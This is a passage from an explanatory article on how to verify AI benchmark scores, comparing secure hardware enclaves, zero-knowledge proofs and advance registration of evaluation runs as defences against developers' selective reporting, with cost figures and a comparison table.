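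Schnabl and colleagues tried the method on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters. The enclaves had no graphics processors and limited memory, so the researchers compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each.

| | Enclave | Same processor type, no enclave | Graphics processor, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
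| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Running a model in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as running it on a graphics processor. The paper reports 21.7 times, but its table shows that this ratio compares an ordinary processor with a graphics processor, both without an enclave. The enclave costs a further 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor, and multiplying the two ratios gives the full figure. At the enclave's speed, a reasoning model would need almost five hours to write 32,000 tokens on one question.

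The researchers expect newer graphics processors with built-in enclaves to cut the overhead to about five times, but when they wrote, such enclaves couldn't span the several processors that the largest models need. Compression also makes the score harder to interpret, because the enclave can certify that the small model came from the large one but not that both would get the same score. Here the scores differed by 7.5 points.

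The signed statement proves that particular code, run on particular weights and questions, produced a particular score, but only if the hardware is secure. Researchers have found several ways to attack the kind of chip used. Running the same test on chips from different manufacturers would make a score harder to forge, but it would also give an attacker more places to steal the weights.

The statement also doesn't show that the test was any good. An enclave would have certified CORE-Bench Hard scores despite the benchmark's grading errors. If an agent used a website during the test, the signature would cover the code that contacted the site but not what the site did.

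### Proving the outputs with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses a type that is short and quick to check, so the reader doesn't have to repeat the computation.

Imagine a model with only two secret weights, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. For the public inputs 2 and 3, the developer says that the output is 13:

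$$2w_1 + 3w_2 = 13$$

The developer could prove, without revealing its weights, that they satisfy the equation. That proof alone would not show which weights the developer used, because many pairs satisfy the equation, including (2, 3) and (5, 1). So the developer first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, called a commitment, and the proof must also show that the weights match it.

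An evaluation of a real model follows the same steps on a much larger scale:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. Software turns the model's calculations into a long list of equations.
3. The developer runs the model on the test questions and generates a proof that the outputs satisfy the equations.
4. Anyone can check the proofs, grade the outputs and confirm the score.

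The developer can't swap in a different model for the difficult questions, because the commitment would no longer match. An enclave requires trust in a chip manufacturer, whereas this method requires trust only in the cryptography and in the software that generated the equations.

The obstacle is the amount of computing needed to generate the proofs. A model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiplications for every token, and the proof has to account for all of them. South and colleagues demonstrated their system on a sample of real models and say it works for any standard neural network, though the computing required varies. Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower than their own, which would rule it out for long agent tests on frontier models.

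The test inputs are also public in South and colleagues' design, so a developer could privately test 27 variants, pick the best one, and only then publish a commitment and a valid proof. The proof would show that the chosen variant earned its score on those questions, but the score would still partly reflect luck, because the developer picked the best of 27.

### Registering runs in advance

Medical researchers deal with selective reporting by registering a trial before it begins, so that others can notice if the results never appear. An AI developer could do the same by filing the model's hash, the benchmark, the settings, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing the headline score. If a developer registered 27 runs and published one, readers would know that 26 were missing.

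Singh and colleagues propose a rule with much the same effect for Chatbot Arena. Every score, including those of private variants, would become permanently public on submission, and a developer could test only a few variants at a time, for example three. Arena already applies part of this rule to public models, since nobody can stop a test or withhold the score once testing starts. But developers can still withdraw unreleased models, and Arena keeps those scores private.

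Private testing lets developers get feedback on unfinished models without revealing their plans, which is a fair argument for it. Registration needn't prevent that, because Arena already gives each private variant its own anonymous label and could publish the number of variants and their scores under those labels, after a delay if necessary.

| | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof | Registration in advance |
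|---|---|---|---|
| Proves which weights produced the score | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Yes | No |
| Proves that customers get the same model | Only if it serves them from an enclave too | Only with a new proof for each answer | No |
| Can keep the questions secret | Yes | Not in South and colleagues' design | Yes |
| Reveals discarded runs | Only if every run has to go through the log | No | Yes, if the developer registered them |
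| Cost | About 48 times a graphics processor in the prototype | Far higher than secure hardware | Very low |

Registration takes the fewest resources of these methods and is the only one aimed directly at selective reporting, but it depends on developers being honest, because anyone with a copy of the questions can run as many unregistered tests as they like. The registry only has to cover runs on the benchmark's own questions. Developers may also use other questions to choose a variant, but a variant that got lucky on those is no more likely to get lucky on the benchmark.

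An auditor could enforce that by combining registration with secure hardware. If the questions were held only by the auditor and inside enclaves, a developer could get a score only through the public log, and readers could count the entries. The auditor would need to replace the questions from time to time and refuse to run unlogged tests. For a benchmark whose questions are already public, the nearest substitute is to retest the chosen model on questions the developer has never seen.
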